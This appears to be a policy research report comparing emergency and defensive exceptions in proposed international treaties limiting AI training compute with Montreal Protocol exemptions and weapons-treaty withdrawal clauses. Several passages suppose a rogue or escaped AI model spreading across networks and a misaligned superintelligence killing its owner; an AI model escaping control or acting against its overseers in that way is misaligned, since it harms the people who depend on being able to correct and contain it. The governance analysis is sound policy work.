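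None of these steps has a deadline, although the draft sets short ones elsewhere. A party accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. A state must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of the Council's decision. If the Director-General had five days to decide on a carve-out and the inspectors had 36 hours to sign, Brazil could start on 7 March and have its model on 11 March. The parties could also agree to treat silence after the deadline as consent, so that a Council member could not block a request by ignoring it.

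An open refusal is harder to deal with. Brazil could complain under Article XI, which covers disputes, but the Council that refused the request would also judge the complaint. Going ahead without permission would be dangerous, because Article II presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. This presumption would apply to a model of virus DNA, and other parties could use it to justify sabotaging or attacking the data centre.

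### A defensive request under the draft

The Council's small size would be a great advantage against a rogue AI that threatened everyone. The Council has to send proposed amendments to all parties with an explanation, but they take effect as soon as it reaches consensus, so two leaders who trusted the evidence could change the limit in a day. They would still have to agree on who would train the defensive model. Under Article XIII, a party doesn't get access to a model it didn't train unless the owner grants it, so China would be consenting to an American head start if American developers trained the model. The leaders could avoid this by agreeing in advance to share the model or train it jointly.

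The procedure fails if the violator is a Council member. Suppose the secret 116-day run in the earlier example belongs to the United States, and China finds evidence of it on day 60. China complains, and the United States must explain the run by day 65. If the explanation is unconvincing, China can request a challenge inspection, but this needs consensus in the Council, and the United States refuses. The United States can also block the Council from finding a violation.

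China might then ask to train a model of its own. The United States can veto the carve-out, and the American inspector at the Chinese data centre can withhold approval. The CTB also shares information about declared runs with both governments, so the United States would learn from the request what China was planning. If China gives notice of withdrawal on day 60, it leaves the agreement on day 425, more than 300 days after the American run has finished.

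A smaller state could not obstruct its accusers in this way. If the United States and China agreed that a third country was cheating, they could send inspectors within a day, demand its AI hardware or call for sanctions. They could also authorise a run of their own, but they would have less reason to because stopping the project would be easier.

### Protective Actions in place of a defensive exception

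China's remaining option would be Article XII, which allows any party to take Protective Actions if there is credible evidence that a state or other actor is working towards superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These can include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes. The party has to try sanctions and similar measures first, unless the matter is urgent. It also has to publish the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, the United States and China could each block a ruling against themselves.

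Under this article, a party may destroy a forbidden data centre but may not train a model to match the one inside. Scher and colleagues prefer this because they think a second forbidden run would only add to the danger. In a talk about the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher says that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over opponents, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner along with everyone else.

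The argument is much weaker for a forbidden model that falls well short of superintelligence. A run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP might give a state better hacking tools without endangering humanity. Its rivals would have to accept the disadvantage or attack a data centre in another country, possibly one with nuclear weapons. A limited right to train a similar model would give them a middle option. False claims are also more dangerous under an exception that allows attacks than under one that allows training, because a government could claim to have credible evidence in order to cripple a rival's lawful data centres, and the review would come after the damage.

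Article XII is also poorly suited to a rogue AI because it covers actors that are developing or deploying superintelligence. An escaped model may not be superintelligent, and lawyers could dispute whether it is an actor.

### Leaving the agreement

Under Article XV, a party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During the twelve months' notice, it must move its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to a place the Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. It remains subject to Protective Actions after it withdraws. Withdrawal would therefore not help a state that wanted to train a larger model, and the state would also lose the clusters it had used to run existing models.

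Scher and colleagues want these barriers because one state's departure could start a race. They also mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft. For example, American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's clusters, or chips could require licences that the other parties would stop renewing if a state withdrew.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a compute limit similar to MIRI's but proposes a much easier exit. The agreement would last five years, but in extraordinary circumstances a party could leave earlier with four months' notice. The emergency Finke has in mind is that a state outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so a party that gave notice when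 construction began would be free to train larger models by the time the outside state was ready. Under the MIRI draft, that party would have to wait another eight months and would have no large clusters left.

The four months depend on a limit far above 10^24 FLOP. Finke assumes a limit of roughly the compute that a single American data centre contributes to a current frontier run, and acknowledges that smaller facilities might take less time to build. Ten thousand chips are enough for 10^24 FLOP, and an outsider might install them in an existing building before the notice period ended.

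Finke scores extraordinary events low on verifiability and on accuracy, meaning how well they track the real risk. Their main advantage is that states keep more sovereignty and so have less reason to cheat. If no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would omit the withdrawal right.

Finke also assumes that the parties cannot switch off one another's chips. If the chips enforced the limit, a withdrawal right of this kind would have to include a way to release them from it when the notice period ends.

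### AI 2040: bargaining case by case

*AI 2040*, a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), recommends a different kind of deal, called Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Companies in several countries scale up their AI slowly and publish all their AI research. For deterrence, Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side can destroy the other's AI hardware but would lose its own in return.

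Plan A leaves disputes over particular uses of compute to negotiation. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises this, citing a passage in which a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. American regulators think the method should be banned, but Chinese regulators think it is fine. The American president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and shout at each other until both ban it. The essay argues that an agreement should leave less room for such contests, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedures do.

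A Plan A author replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome proposals for a better procedure. The author thought open research and the threat of compute destruction would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise case by case. The critic was not persuaded that leaders would put their economies at a rival's mercy without knowing how disagreements would be settled.

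An emergency request would presumably go through the same bargaining. The applicant would start from a better position than under the MIRI draft, because in the scenario a training practice becomes illegal everywhere only once most nations, weighted by influence, consider it unsafe. Until then, a government with an emergency could begin its run and leave others to object. This helps powerful countries more than weak ones, because a single threatening phone call could stop a weak country's run. The critic's objection is also strongest in an emergency, when leaders have the least time to invent a procedure.

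If China mistook a defensive American run against a rogue AI for a bid for dominance, the two countries could destroy the data centres that both needed to fight the AI. The critic compares Plan A with nuclear deterrence, in which radar gives a fairly clear sign that missiles are on their way. No similar sign would reveal a dangerous advance in AI, and governments would depend on experts who often disagree. Governments might also use the threat of destroying hardware for other purposes. A country that relied less on AI chips than its rival might gain from destroying both countries' hardware.

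Open research would make false claims easier to expose, since other governments could examine how the emergency model was trained, but a rogue AI or a hostile state could read the same material. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement worried that researchers might publish an algorithm so efficient that it produced superhuman AI on modest hardware, which limits on data centres wouldn't prevent. One of the authors answered that restricting publication would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks, but was open to stricter rules if governments found the will for them. Another participant noted that if only Washington and Beijing knew the algorithm, either could run it in secret.

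The two governments may also lack abilities the plan needs. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China is poorly suited to independent audits and truthful disclosure of work linked to its military, while the United States is much less able to direct companies and infrastructure quickly. A state requesting a defensive exception would need both abilities, because it would have to disclose sensitive evidence and then take control of private data centres within days.

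### Keep the Future Human: a higher limit and fewer exceptions

The parties could also set the limit high enough that few emergencies would require exceeding it. In Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes a cap of 10^27 FLOP on the total computation behind any AI model's output, 1,000 times the threshold of the MIRI ban. A second cap, of 10^20 FLOP per second, would limit how fast an AI system may run. The chapter contains no emergency or defensive exemption. Aguirre calls both caps adjustable but doesn't describe a procedure for adjusting them in a crisis.

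The pandemic model would use 0.3% of the training cap. Cyber defenders could train a model using 26 times the computation used to train Llama 3.1. The speed cap might affect them more, because it restricts inference, which the MIRI draft mostly does not. Each copy of the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier cyber defence example needs about 10^13 FLOP per second, so ten million copies would reach the speed cap if the rules counted them as one system.

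Licensing might still delay a biology model. Aguirre also wants developers to obtain licences, with requirements that rise with a system's capability. At the top level, developers would have to guarantee safety and control before starting development. Aguirre suggests that an expert virology system should probably face stricter scrutiny even if it is narrow and cannot act by itself. In a pandemic, an emergency procedure for these licences may be more useful than one for the compute cap.

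Raising the cap temporarily would be technically easy, because the chips Aguirre proposes would run on metered licences and the issuer could grant a larger one. By default, the company that sold the chips would issue the licences. A foreign government would then have to ask a firm such as Nvidia for the increase, and Washington could press the firm to refuse. Aguirre's alternative is to require signatures from several parties, which would bring back the problem of vetoes.

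The high cap would allow the training runs that Scher and colleagues most want to prevent. They chose a low cap because nobody knows how much computation produces a dangerous model. Aguirre accepts that better algorithms could make a lower cap necessary. A study Aguirre cites found that the computation needed for the same image-recognition performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the parties lowered the cap at that rate, it would fall from 10^27 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP in a little over six years, and the pandemic model would then need an exception.

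## The Montreal Protocol's essential, critical and emergency use exemptions

The exceptions in the MIRI draft are untested, whereas those in the Montreal Protocol have a long record. Under this 1987 treaty, governments have phased out 99.5% of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the office that administers it. Some uses of these chemicals were urgent or hard to replace, so the parties made exceptions. Essential uses and critical uses need the other parties' approval in advance. In an emergency, a party can use a small amount of the pesticide methyl bromide and justify it afterwards. Quarantine treatments with methyl bromide need no approval, and there is no limit on the amount used.

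### Essential uses: asthma inhalers

Asthma inhalers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy ozone, to propel the medicine. When governments banned CFCs, manufacturers could not yet replace all the CFC inhalers that patients needed. The US Environmental Protection Agency's overview *Exemptions from the Class I Phaseout* lists inhalers for asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as an essential use.

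The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25* set out the test for essential uses in 1992. A use is essential only if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and if no feasible alternative is acceptable for health and the environment. Even then, the parties may permit new production only if users have taken all economically feasible steps to limit the use and its emissions, and if existing stocks are insufficient. An inhaler that keeps a patient breathing clearly meets the health condition, so the harder question was whether there was a feasible and acceptable alternative.

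A government nominates the use at least nine months before the meeting of the parties that will decide on it, or six months for halons, which put out fires. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, a group of experts, reports at least three months before the meeting, advising on the quantity, the duration and whether stocks could replace new production. Its later reports identify uses that no longer qualify. The parties were still considering nominations for inhalers in 2013. The Ozone Secretariat's list of decisions from their 2012 meeting includes an exemption for a CFC in the Russian aerospace industry.

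The next requests may be for aviation. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Progress Report* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of halon 1301, which protects aircraft engines and cargo holds from fire, will run out between 2031 and 2039. If airlines then need new production, the procedure may not suit them, because no country can work out its own aviation needs year by year. A rogue AI that spread across many countries' networks would cause a similar problem under a compute limit, since it would not be obvious which government should request the exception.

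### Critical uses: methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a toxic gas that farmers injected into soil to kill pests before planting crops such as strawberries. Developed countries had to stop producing and consuming it by 1 January 2005, and developing countries by 2015. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6* of 1997 sets the test for critical-use exemptions, which is more commercial than the test for essential uses. It requires that a shortage would cause "a significant market disruption" and that growers have no feasible alternative that suits their crops and circumstances. The conditions on emissions and stocks are similar to those for essential uses. Applicants must also show that they are trying to develop alternatives, which for developed countries means having a research programme.

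The panel considers the whole test for essential uses. For critical uses, it reviews the claims about alternatives, emissions, stocks and research, but the applicant alone determines whether a shortage would disrupt the market. A compute agreement might similarly let biologists judge whether an existing model would be good enough for a vaccine project, but leave each government to decide whether its national security was at stake, since few governments would let a panel decide that.

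A specialist committee of the panel does most of the evaluation of nominations. According to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), the committee's members declare their interests and agree on recommendations by consensus. They can recommend the full amount requested or less, or ask the applicant for more information. They use standard assumptions, such as the dose a field needs, and can change them only if the parties agree beforehand. This makes it harder to treat one country more generously than another.

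The process takes most of a year. Canada's last request was for 2.85 tonnes of methyl bromide to treat a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island in 2025. Nominations were due in January 2024, the committee met in March, the panel published its final report in August, and the parties approved the request that autumn. Growers can plan around this because they know the planting season in advance, but a government facing a new virus could not wait that long.

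### Up to 20 tonnes on notification

At the same 1997 meeting, the parties adopted a much faster rule. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/7* allows a party that faces "an emergency event" to use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide once it has notified the Secretariat. The Secretariat and the panel then evaluate the use against the critical-use criteria. The next meeting of the parties reviews it and gives guidance on future emergencies, including whether 20 tonnes is the right amount.

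The decision does not define an emergency, require evidence beforehand or set a penalty for a false claim. The main protection is the small quantity allowed. European Sources Online puts the number of parties at 183 in 2004. If each had used the rule once in 2005, together they would have added 3,660 tonnes, less than a quarter of that year's critical-use exemptions. However, the decision does not limit how often a party may use the rule.

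A fixed ceiling can also loosen over time. The 20-tonne ceiling was equal to about 0.1% of all critical-use exemptions in 2005 but five times the total in 2024. A ceiling in FLOP would loosen as algorithms improved, so the parties would need to review it even if nobody had abused the rule.

Chips could apply a rule like this if they accepted one government's signature for a run below the ceiling and tracked how much that government had already used. In the earlier example, a ceiling of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would have let Brazil start training its virus model on the day it notified the others.

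### The dispute over American requests

In November 2003, before the first critical-use exemption took effect, the parties met in Nairobi and failed to agree on exemptions for 2005. European Sources Online reports that the European Commission mainly blamed demands by the United States and several other countries, including some EU members, for far-reaching exemptions.

The United States had asked for the most. The Congressional Research Service (2004) puts the US requests at 39% of 1991 production levels for 2005 and 34% for 2006. According to the Pesticide Action Network, a campaign group, use had already fallen to 30% of 1991 levels, so the request would have increased use just as the ban began.

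The parties held an extraordinary meeting in Montreal in March 2004. According to Logan's *U.S. Seizes Opening for Ozone-Depleting Substance* (2004), the United States wanted methyl bromide exemptions approved until 2007, while the EU argued for a single year. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–26 March 2004* (2004) describes the compromise, a "double cap" that limited both how much methyl bromide a country could use for critical purposes and how much it could newly produce or import. If the second limit was lower, the country had to make up the difference from stocks. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision Ex.I/3*, the parties approved exemptions for 2005 only, which they described as "limited, temporary derogations", and put off an American proposal for multi-year exemptions.

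At their regular meeting later in 2004, the parties could not finish the exemptions for 2006, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that they had to schedule a second extraordinary meeting for mid-2005. The American exemption for 2005 also grew. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2005) authorised another 611 tonnes for supplemental uses, and the parties approved a total of 9,553 tonnes for the United States, or 60% of all critical-use exemptions that year.

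Countries used less than their exemptions allowed. According to the figures they reported to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, American users consumed 7,170 tonnes in 2005, or 75% of their exemption. Users in the EU, which had argued for restraint, consumed only 58% of theirs. Applicants for extra compute would probably also ask for more than they need, and unused permission is riskier if a laboratory can use it for a different model, which a licence for one named run would prevent.

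American companies also held 12,994 tonnes of methyl bromide in 2004, more than the entire US exemption for 2005. The treaty permits new production only if existing stocks are insufficient. But the panel notes that privately owned stocks may not be readily available to the growers who need them. Companies may also hold stocks for quarantine treatments or for other countries.

Existing AI models are the closest equivalent to stocks. A compute agreement could allow a new emergency run only if no existing model could do the job, even after fine-tuning. The best existing model might belong to a foreign company that refused to share it, so the parties would also have to agree in advance on access to existing models.

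### From 16,050 tonnes to 2.85

The totals below are the sums of the amounts that the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel lists for each country. The figure for 2025 comes from the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*.

| Year | All critical-use exemptions (tonnes) | United States (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | 9,553 |
| 2006 | 13,418 | 8,082 |
| 2007 | 9,161 | 6,749 |
| 2008 | 6,990 | 5,356 |
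| 2009 | 5,255 | 4,262 |
| 2010 | 3,863 | 3,235 |
| 2011 | 2,343 | 2,055 |
| 2012 | 1,261 | 994 |
| 2013 | 611 | 562 |
| 2014 | 484 | 442 |
| 2015 | 745 | 377 |
| 2016 | 658 | 235 |
| 2017 | 290 | 0 |
| 2018 | 245 | 0 |
| 2019 | 117 | 0 |
| 2020 | 89 | 0 |
| 2021 | 70 | 0 |
| 2022 | 44 | 0 |
| 2023 | 53 | 0 |
| 2024 | 3.9 | 0 |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 0 |

The rise in 2015 came from Argentina, China and Mexico, which needed exemptions once the ban applied to developing countries. The EU had none after 2008. The United States stopped eight years later, and its share of the total reached 92% in 2013. Canada promised not to request an exemption for 2026, and its pesticide regulator cancelled the use of methyl bromide on soil before planting, as *Farms.com* reported in *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025). The panel received no nominations in 2026 and considers the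 phase-out of these uses complete.

The system therefore worked eventually, although the last exemption came two decades after the ban. The exemptions shrank mainly because developed countries asked for less, from 18,704 tonnes for 2005 to 484 for 2014. Refusals by the panel and the parties played a smaller part, since the parties approved at least 80% of the requested tonnage in every year of that period. Having to defend each request may have discouraged some, but the tonnages alone can't show how many.

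### Quarantine treatments, with no ceiling

Exporters and importers also use methyl bromide on logs, fruit and other goods. Quarantine treatments stop pests from reaching countries where they could do serious damage, and pre-shipment treatments meet official requirements just before export. Both uses are exempt from the ban. For example, a clause for developing countries in the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* excludes them from the totals used to judge a country's compliance. Governments report the amounts but do not have to nominate the uses or justify them to the panel.

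Reported use of methyl bromide for these treatments was about 8,000 tonnes in 2024, half the amount exempted for critical uses in 2005 and roughly 2,000 times the amount exempted in 2024. Use had fallen by about 20% over the previous few years but rose slightly in 2024. It has dropped significantly in developed countries since 2021, though some of the fumigation may have moved to the developing countries that import the goods. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel also reports that the amount of methyl bromide in the atmosphere has barely declined since 2019, and that these treatments still release 6,000 to 7,000 tonnes a year.

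The scope of the exemption has also caused trouble. The United States is the only country that classifies the treatment of nursery soil as quarantine. The panel cites a figure of up to 1,476 tonnes for this purpose in 2009. Other countries treated it as a controlled use, so Canada had to justify about five tonnes a year for its strawberry nursery to an international committee. American nurseries appear to use less now, but the committee has no accurate figures. A biology exemption from a compute limit would similarly encourage people to relabel other work as biology.

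### Why the quarantine exemption lasted

Substitutes explain part of the difference. Farmers can replace methyl bromide in soil with other chemicals, steam, grafted plants or growing without soil, and the panel reports excellent results from combinations of methods. EPA's *List of Critical Uses* lists ginger, tobacco and golf courses among the American uses that lost their critical status as users switched to alternatives. In developing countries, growers had replaced 91.5% of the controlled uses by the 2015 deadline, largely with international funding. Prince Edward Island took longer because concerns about groundwater ruled out the main chemical alternatives and growing without soil was hard to scale up.

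Some quarantine treatments are harder to replace, and the panel expects that many countries may need methyl bromide against specific pests for a long time. Exporters also can't switch methods on their own, because the importing country sets the treatment requirements. Uruguay's use rose to 142 tonnes in 2022 as it sent more logs to India, which required methyl bromide. Its use roughly halved the next year when those exports fell.

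A lack of substitutes cannot be the whole explanation, however. The panel considers several alternatives for pre-shipment treatment safer than methyl bromide and at least as effective. Some countries have made large cuts without an international ceiling. China used about 300 tonnes a year on wooden packaging in 2012–2014 but 2 tonnes in 2023, after switching to heat treatment. New Zealand cut its quarantine and pre-shipment use from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 in 2024. Exporters turned to phosphine gas and stripped the bark from logs, while stricter rules on emissions made methyl bromide more expensive. But part of the reduction came from treating some logs in India instead.

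The critical-use system most likely worked because substitutes existed and applicants had to show, usually every year, why they could not use them. Under the quarantine exemption, a user with a good substitute can keep using methyl bromide unless a national government or a trading partner intervenes. The panel has suggested removing pre-shipment uses from the exemption. Supply may fall first, because the only American producer plans to stop production at the end of 2026.

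The Protocol's example suggests that medical permissions to exceed compute limits should expire and need a new justification, rather than forming a permanent exemption for biology. A renewal could require evidence that existing models and smaller runs had failed. A yearly procedure would suit a reserve model better than an outbreak, for which the parties would still need something like the 20-tonne rule.

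### Where the comparison with compute fails

A tonne of pesticide gives no lasting strategic lead because the grower uses it up, while a trained model remains useful after the emergency. When the parties allowed California's growers more methyl bromide, other governments might have worried about the ozone layer or cheaper strawberries, but not about their military position. This made it easier for them to approve most of what the United States requested. China would have much more to lose from approving an American training run.

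The harm from methyl bromide is also gradual. An unjustified use of 20 tonnes adds a little to the damage, and the parties can tighten the rule at their next meeting. Review afterwards would be much less useful if one forbidden training run produced an AI system that nobody could control. A notification rule for compute would need a ceiling low enough that the parties could tolerate a false claim, so it could not cover the largest defensive models.

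Experts could also reduce a request for pesticide fairly easily, since half the gas can treat half the fields. But half the computation for a training run produces a weaker model, which might be good enough or might be useless. The panel could use field trials to estimate what growers needed, whereas a panel on AI would often have to predict a model's abilities before anyone had trained it.

Scientists can check reported use of methyl bromide against measurements of the gas in the atmosphere, but the check is imperfect. Publications cited by the panel found unexplained emissions of roughly 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year in China, and their source remains unclear. A secret training run leaves no such trace in the atmosphere, so investigators would have to look for chips, electricity use or people willing to talk.

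Finally, growers had no reason to want methyl bromide once a substitute worked as well at a similar price, but governments may want the most capable AI because their rivals lack it. Better algorithms would let them do a given task with less compute, but would also increase what they could gain from a larger run. Requests to exceed a compute limit could therefore grow, even if the alternatives for handling each emergency improved.

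## Defensive permissions and withdrawal rights in weapons treaties

Governments could approve one another's requests for methyl bromide fairly easily because extra pesticide gives no state a military advantage. Extra computation might give one, so weapons treaties are a closer comparison. The treaties on biological and chemical weapons both permit defensive work with the agents they ban, because researchers need some of an agent to test a vaccine, an antidote or a gas mask against it. Many weapons treaties also let a party leave if its security is at stake.

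### Biological agents: a purpose without a limit

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans agents of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Vaccine research and tests of protective equipment therefore remain legal. The convention does not specify how much anthrax a vaccine programme may grow, and it has no inspectors. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

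The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme at about the same time as it joined the convention. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and other medical products. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Foreign governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. When American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991, Soviet officials maintained that the work was defensive. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

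The protective clause gave Soviet officials a plausible answer to most questions about the programme, although it did not make the programme legal, and a government willing to lie might have built it under a stricter treaty. Fermenters, virulent strains and aerosol test chambers all have defensive uses, so whether they violated the convention depended on scale and intent. Outsiders could not measure the scale, and the convention set no numerical limit. Negotiators later spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

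A compute agreement that allowed any training "for defensive purposes" would have the same weakness. Intent would be even harder to judge, because one model can often both attack and defend. But chips can count operations, which would make the scale of training easier to judge, so negotiators would have little reason to leave out a ceiling on it.

### Chemical agents: fixed quantities in declared places

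The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, puts the most dangerous agents on a list called Schedule 1. A state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total for all permitted purposes, and may acquire no more than one tonne a year. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* also gives limits for each kind of facility.

| Where a state makes the agents | Permitted purposes | Yearly limit | Declared and inspected? |
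|---|---|---|---|
| One "single small-scale facility" | Research, medical, pharmaceutical, protective | 1 tonne, the national total | Yes |
| One further facility | Protective | 10 kg | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kg each | Yes |
| Small laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Under 100 g each | No |

Protective work is more strictly controlled than medical research, because no quantity of it is exempt from declaration. At the main facility, no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, all vessels above five litres may hold a combined 500 litres at most, and the production lines may not run continuously. With these limits, the plant could not quickly produce enough for an arsenal, even if inspectors missed a false entry in the records. A tonne is very little by military standards, since Russia once declared about 40,000 tonnes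 of chemical weapons, but it could still kill many people.

Each state approves its own facilities, and no other government can veto them. The state must describe a new facility at least 180 days before operations begin, and then report every year on what it made, used and stored and what it expects to make. Inspectors visit and can install monitoring instruments. In an emergency, the state can start work at once in a facility it has already declared, but the notice period would make a new one available too late. Transfers of Schedule 1 agents between countries normally require 30 days' notice. The parties have made one exception for urgency, which lets a state send up to five milligrams of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, for medical or diagnostic use if it gives notice by the time of the transfer.

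In the years before the COVID-19 pandemic, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) made about 240 inspections a year at industrial and research sites, including around a dozen at Schedule 1 facilities. Nobody has publicly shown that a state built up a stockpile inside a Schedule 1 facility. The known violations happened outside these facilities. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 without declaring its whole programme and used sarin again in 2017. In 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent, and Britain held Russia responsible.

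Novichoks were not on Schedule 1 at the time. Using them as weapons was still illegal, but the quantity limits and declarations applied only to listed agents. According to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022), the parties amended the list for the first time in 2019, adding three families of chemicals and one individual chemical. Any party may demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years. Quantity limits seem to have prevented abuse of declared defensive work but done little about secret laboratories. A ceiling on defensive training would likewise do nothing about hidden chips.

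A compute agreement could copy the limit on equipment. At 10^15 FLOP per second each, 100 H100s could perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP a year, roughly what the pandemic model in the earlier examples needs. Inspectors could count the chips even if they distrusted the chips' internal counters. But the run would take almost a year, so a facility this small could maintain a reserve model, though it could not train a new one in time to respond to an outbreak.

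The chemical limits work because defence needs far less of the agent than attack does. A laboratory can test many gas masks with a few grams. Defenders against a rogue AI can also do some of their work on a small scale. For example, training an existing model in simulated networks would take 8 × 10^22 FLOP, by the earlier estimate. But if they need a model as capable as the rogue AI, any compute limit low enough to prevent a dangerous model will also prevent the defensive one.

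### Article X and North Korea

Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and describe the events. Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, explains that each party decides for itself whether its reasons are sufficient. International law may require the party to decide in good faith, but the NPT has no procedure for checking whether it did. Some trade rules contain similar self-judged clauses.

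North Korea used Article X to resist an inspection. In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found that the country had probably separated more plutonium than it had declared. American satellite images showed two undeclared buildings, of a type that usually stores nuclear waste, which North Korea had camouflaged. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, recounts that on 25 February 1993 the agency's board gave North Korea three months to admit inspectors. On 12 March North Korea gave notice of withdrawal instead. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005) list the two "extraordinary events" it cited, a military exercise that it considered threatening and an alleged lack of objectivity among the inspectors who were trying to find out whether it was cheating.

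According to the Acronym Institute, China would not support action to restrain North Korea, so the Security Council only called on North Korea to admit inspectors. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, the United States persuaded North Korea to suspend it. In an October 1994 agreement, North Korea promised to freeze and eventually dismantle its existing nuclear plants in return for two power reactors worth about $4 billion, fuel oil and assurances against nuclear attack. The IAEA would have to wait at least five years to see the two buildings. Fischer reports that critics thought the agreement rewarded North Korea for stopping something it should never have started, while supporters believed it had averted a war.

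The arrangement broke down in late 2002, after the United States said that North Korea had admitted to a uranium enrichment programme. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* records that North Korea began to cut the agency's seals on 22 December and ordered its inspectors out five days later. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would withdraw the next day, arguing that all but one day of the notice period had already passed in 1993. Kirgis thinks North Korea failed to give the required notice, but is not certain that this made the withdrawal invalid. The parties have never issued an agreed statement on the matter. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, and AFP's *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026) reports that the country has now conducted six tests and probably has dozens of warheads.

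The NPT partly worked in this case. Park argues in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* that the treaty exposed the violations as intended and gave other states legitimate grounds to respond, although it could not prevent the withdrawal. But other governments had almost four years between the withdrawal and the first test, and still didn't stop the programme. They would have much less time under a compute limit, because a state with 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in a little over a day once it was free of the limit. Nearly all of the warning would therefore have to come from the notice period.

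Chips could enforce that period more reliably than the NPT did. A signed notice would start a timer in each chip, and the limit would remain until the timer ended. The programmers would have to decide in advance whether suspending a notice pauses the timer or resets it. Resetting seems clearly better, since otherwise a party could give notice, suspend it on the last day and keep the right to leave overnight for years. The parties would also have to decide whether a state under investigation may leave. Barring exit could let a false accusation trap an honest state in the treaty, but allowing it would let others leave as North Korea did. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that members of Iran's parliament were debating an exit from the NPT in November 2026.

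### The landmine withdrawals of 2025

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel landmines. A party may withdraw for any reason by giving six months' notice and a full explanation. If it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains bound until the conflict is over. The drafters wanted the ban to hold in war, when armies would be most tempted to break it.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025 that they were leaving the mine ban convention, and Finland and Poland had done the same by 20 August. According to MAG, a charity that clears mines, the three Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December. Finland's followed on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. All five states have said they fear Russia, which never joined the convention. In its notice, reproduced in the United Nations' *Estonia* (2025), Estonia calls its withdrawal a "limited and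 proportionate response" and argues that mines could help slow an invasion. Poland argues in its own notice, in the United Nations' *Poland* (2025), that an enemy could exploit "the military asymmetry" created by Poland's restraint.

These reasons are much easier to verify than North Korea's, since anyone can see that Russia has invaded a neighbour. A state would probably give similar reasons for leaving a compute agreement if a rival outside it were training larger models. The other parties to the mine ban treaty could do little about the withdrawals. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, reports that these parties expressed "regret" at their annual meeting, and that Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to start producing mines again. Mines Action Canada (2025) quotes a campaigner who thought it showed "remarkably bad faith" to abandon such a commitment as soon as conflict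 seemed possible.

Ukraine could not leave the Ottawa Convention because it was already at war. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025), its foreign ministry argued that Russia's use of mines had put the country in an unequal position and that the convention restricted its right to self-defence. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the convention instead. The other parties replied that the convention does not allow suspension. The dispute was still open in December 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

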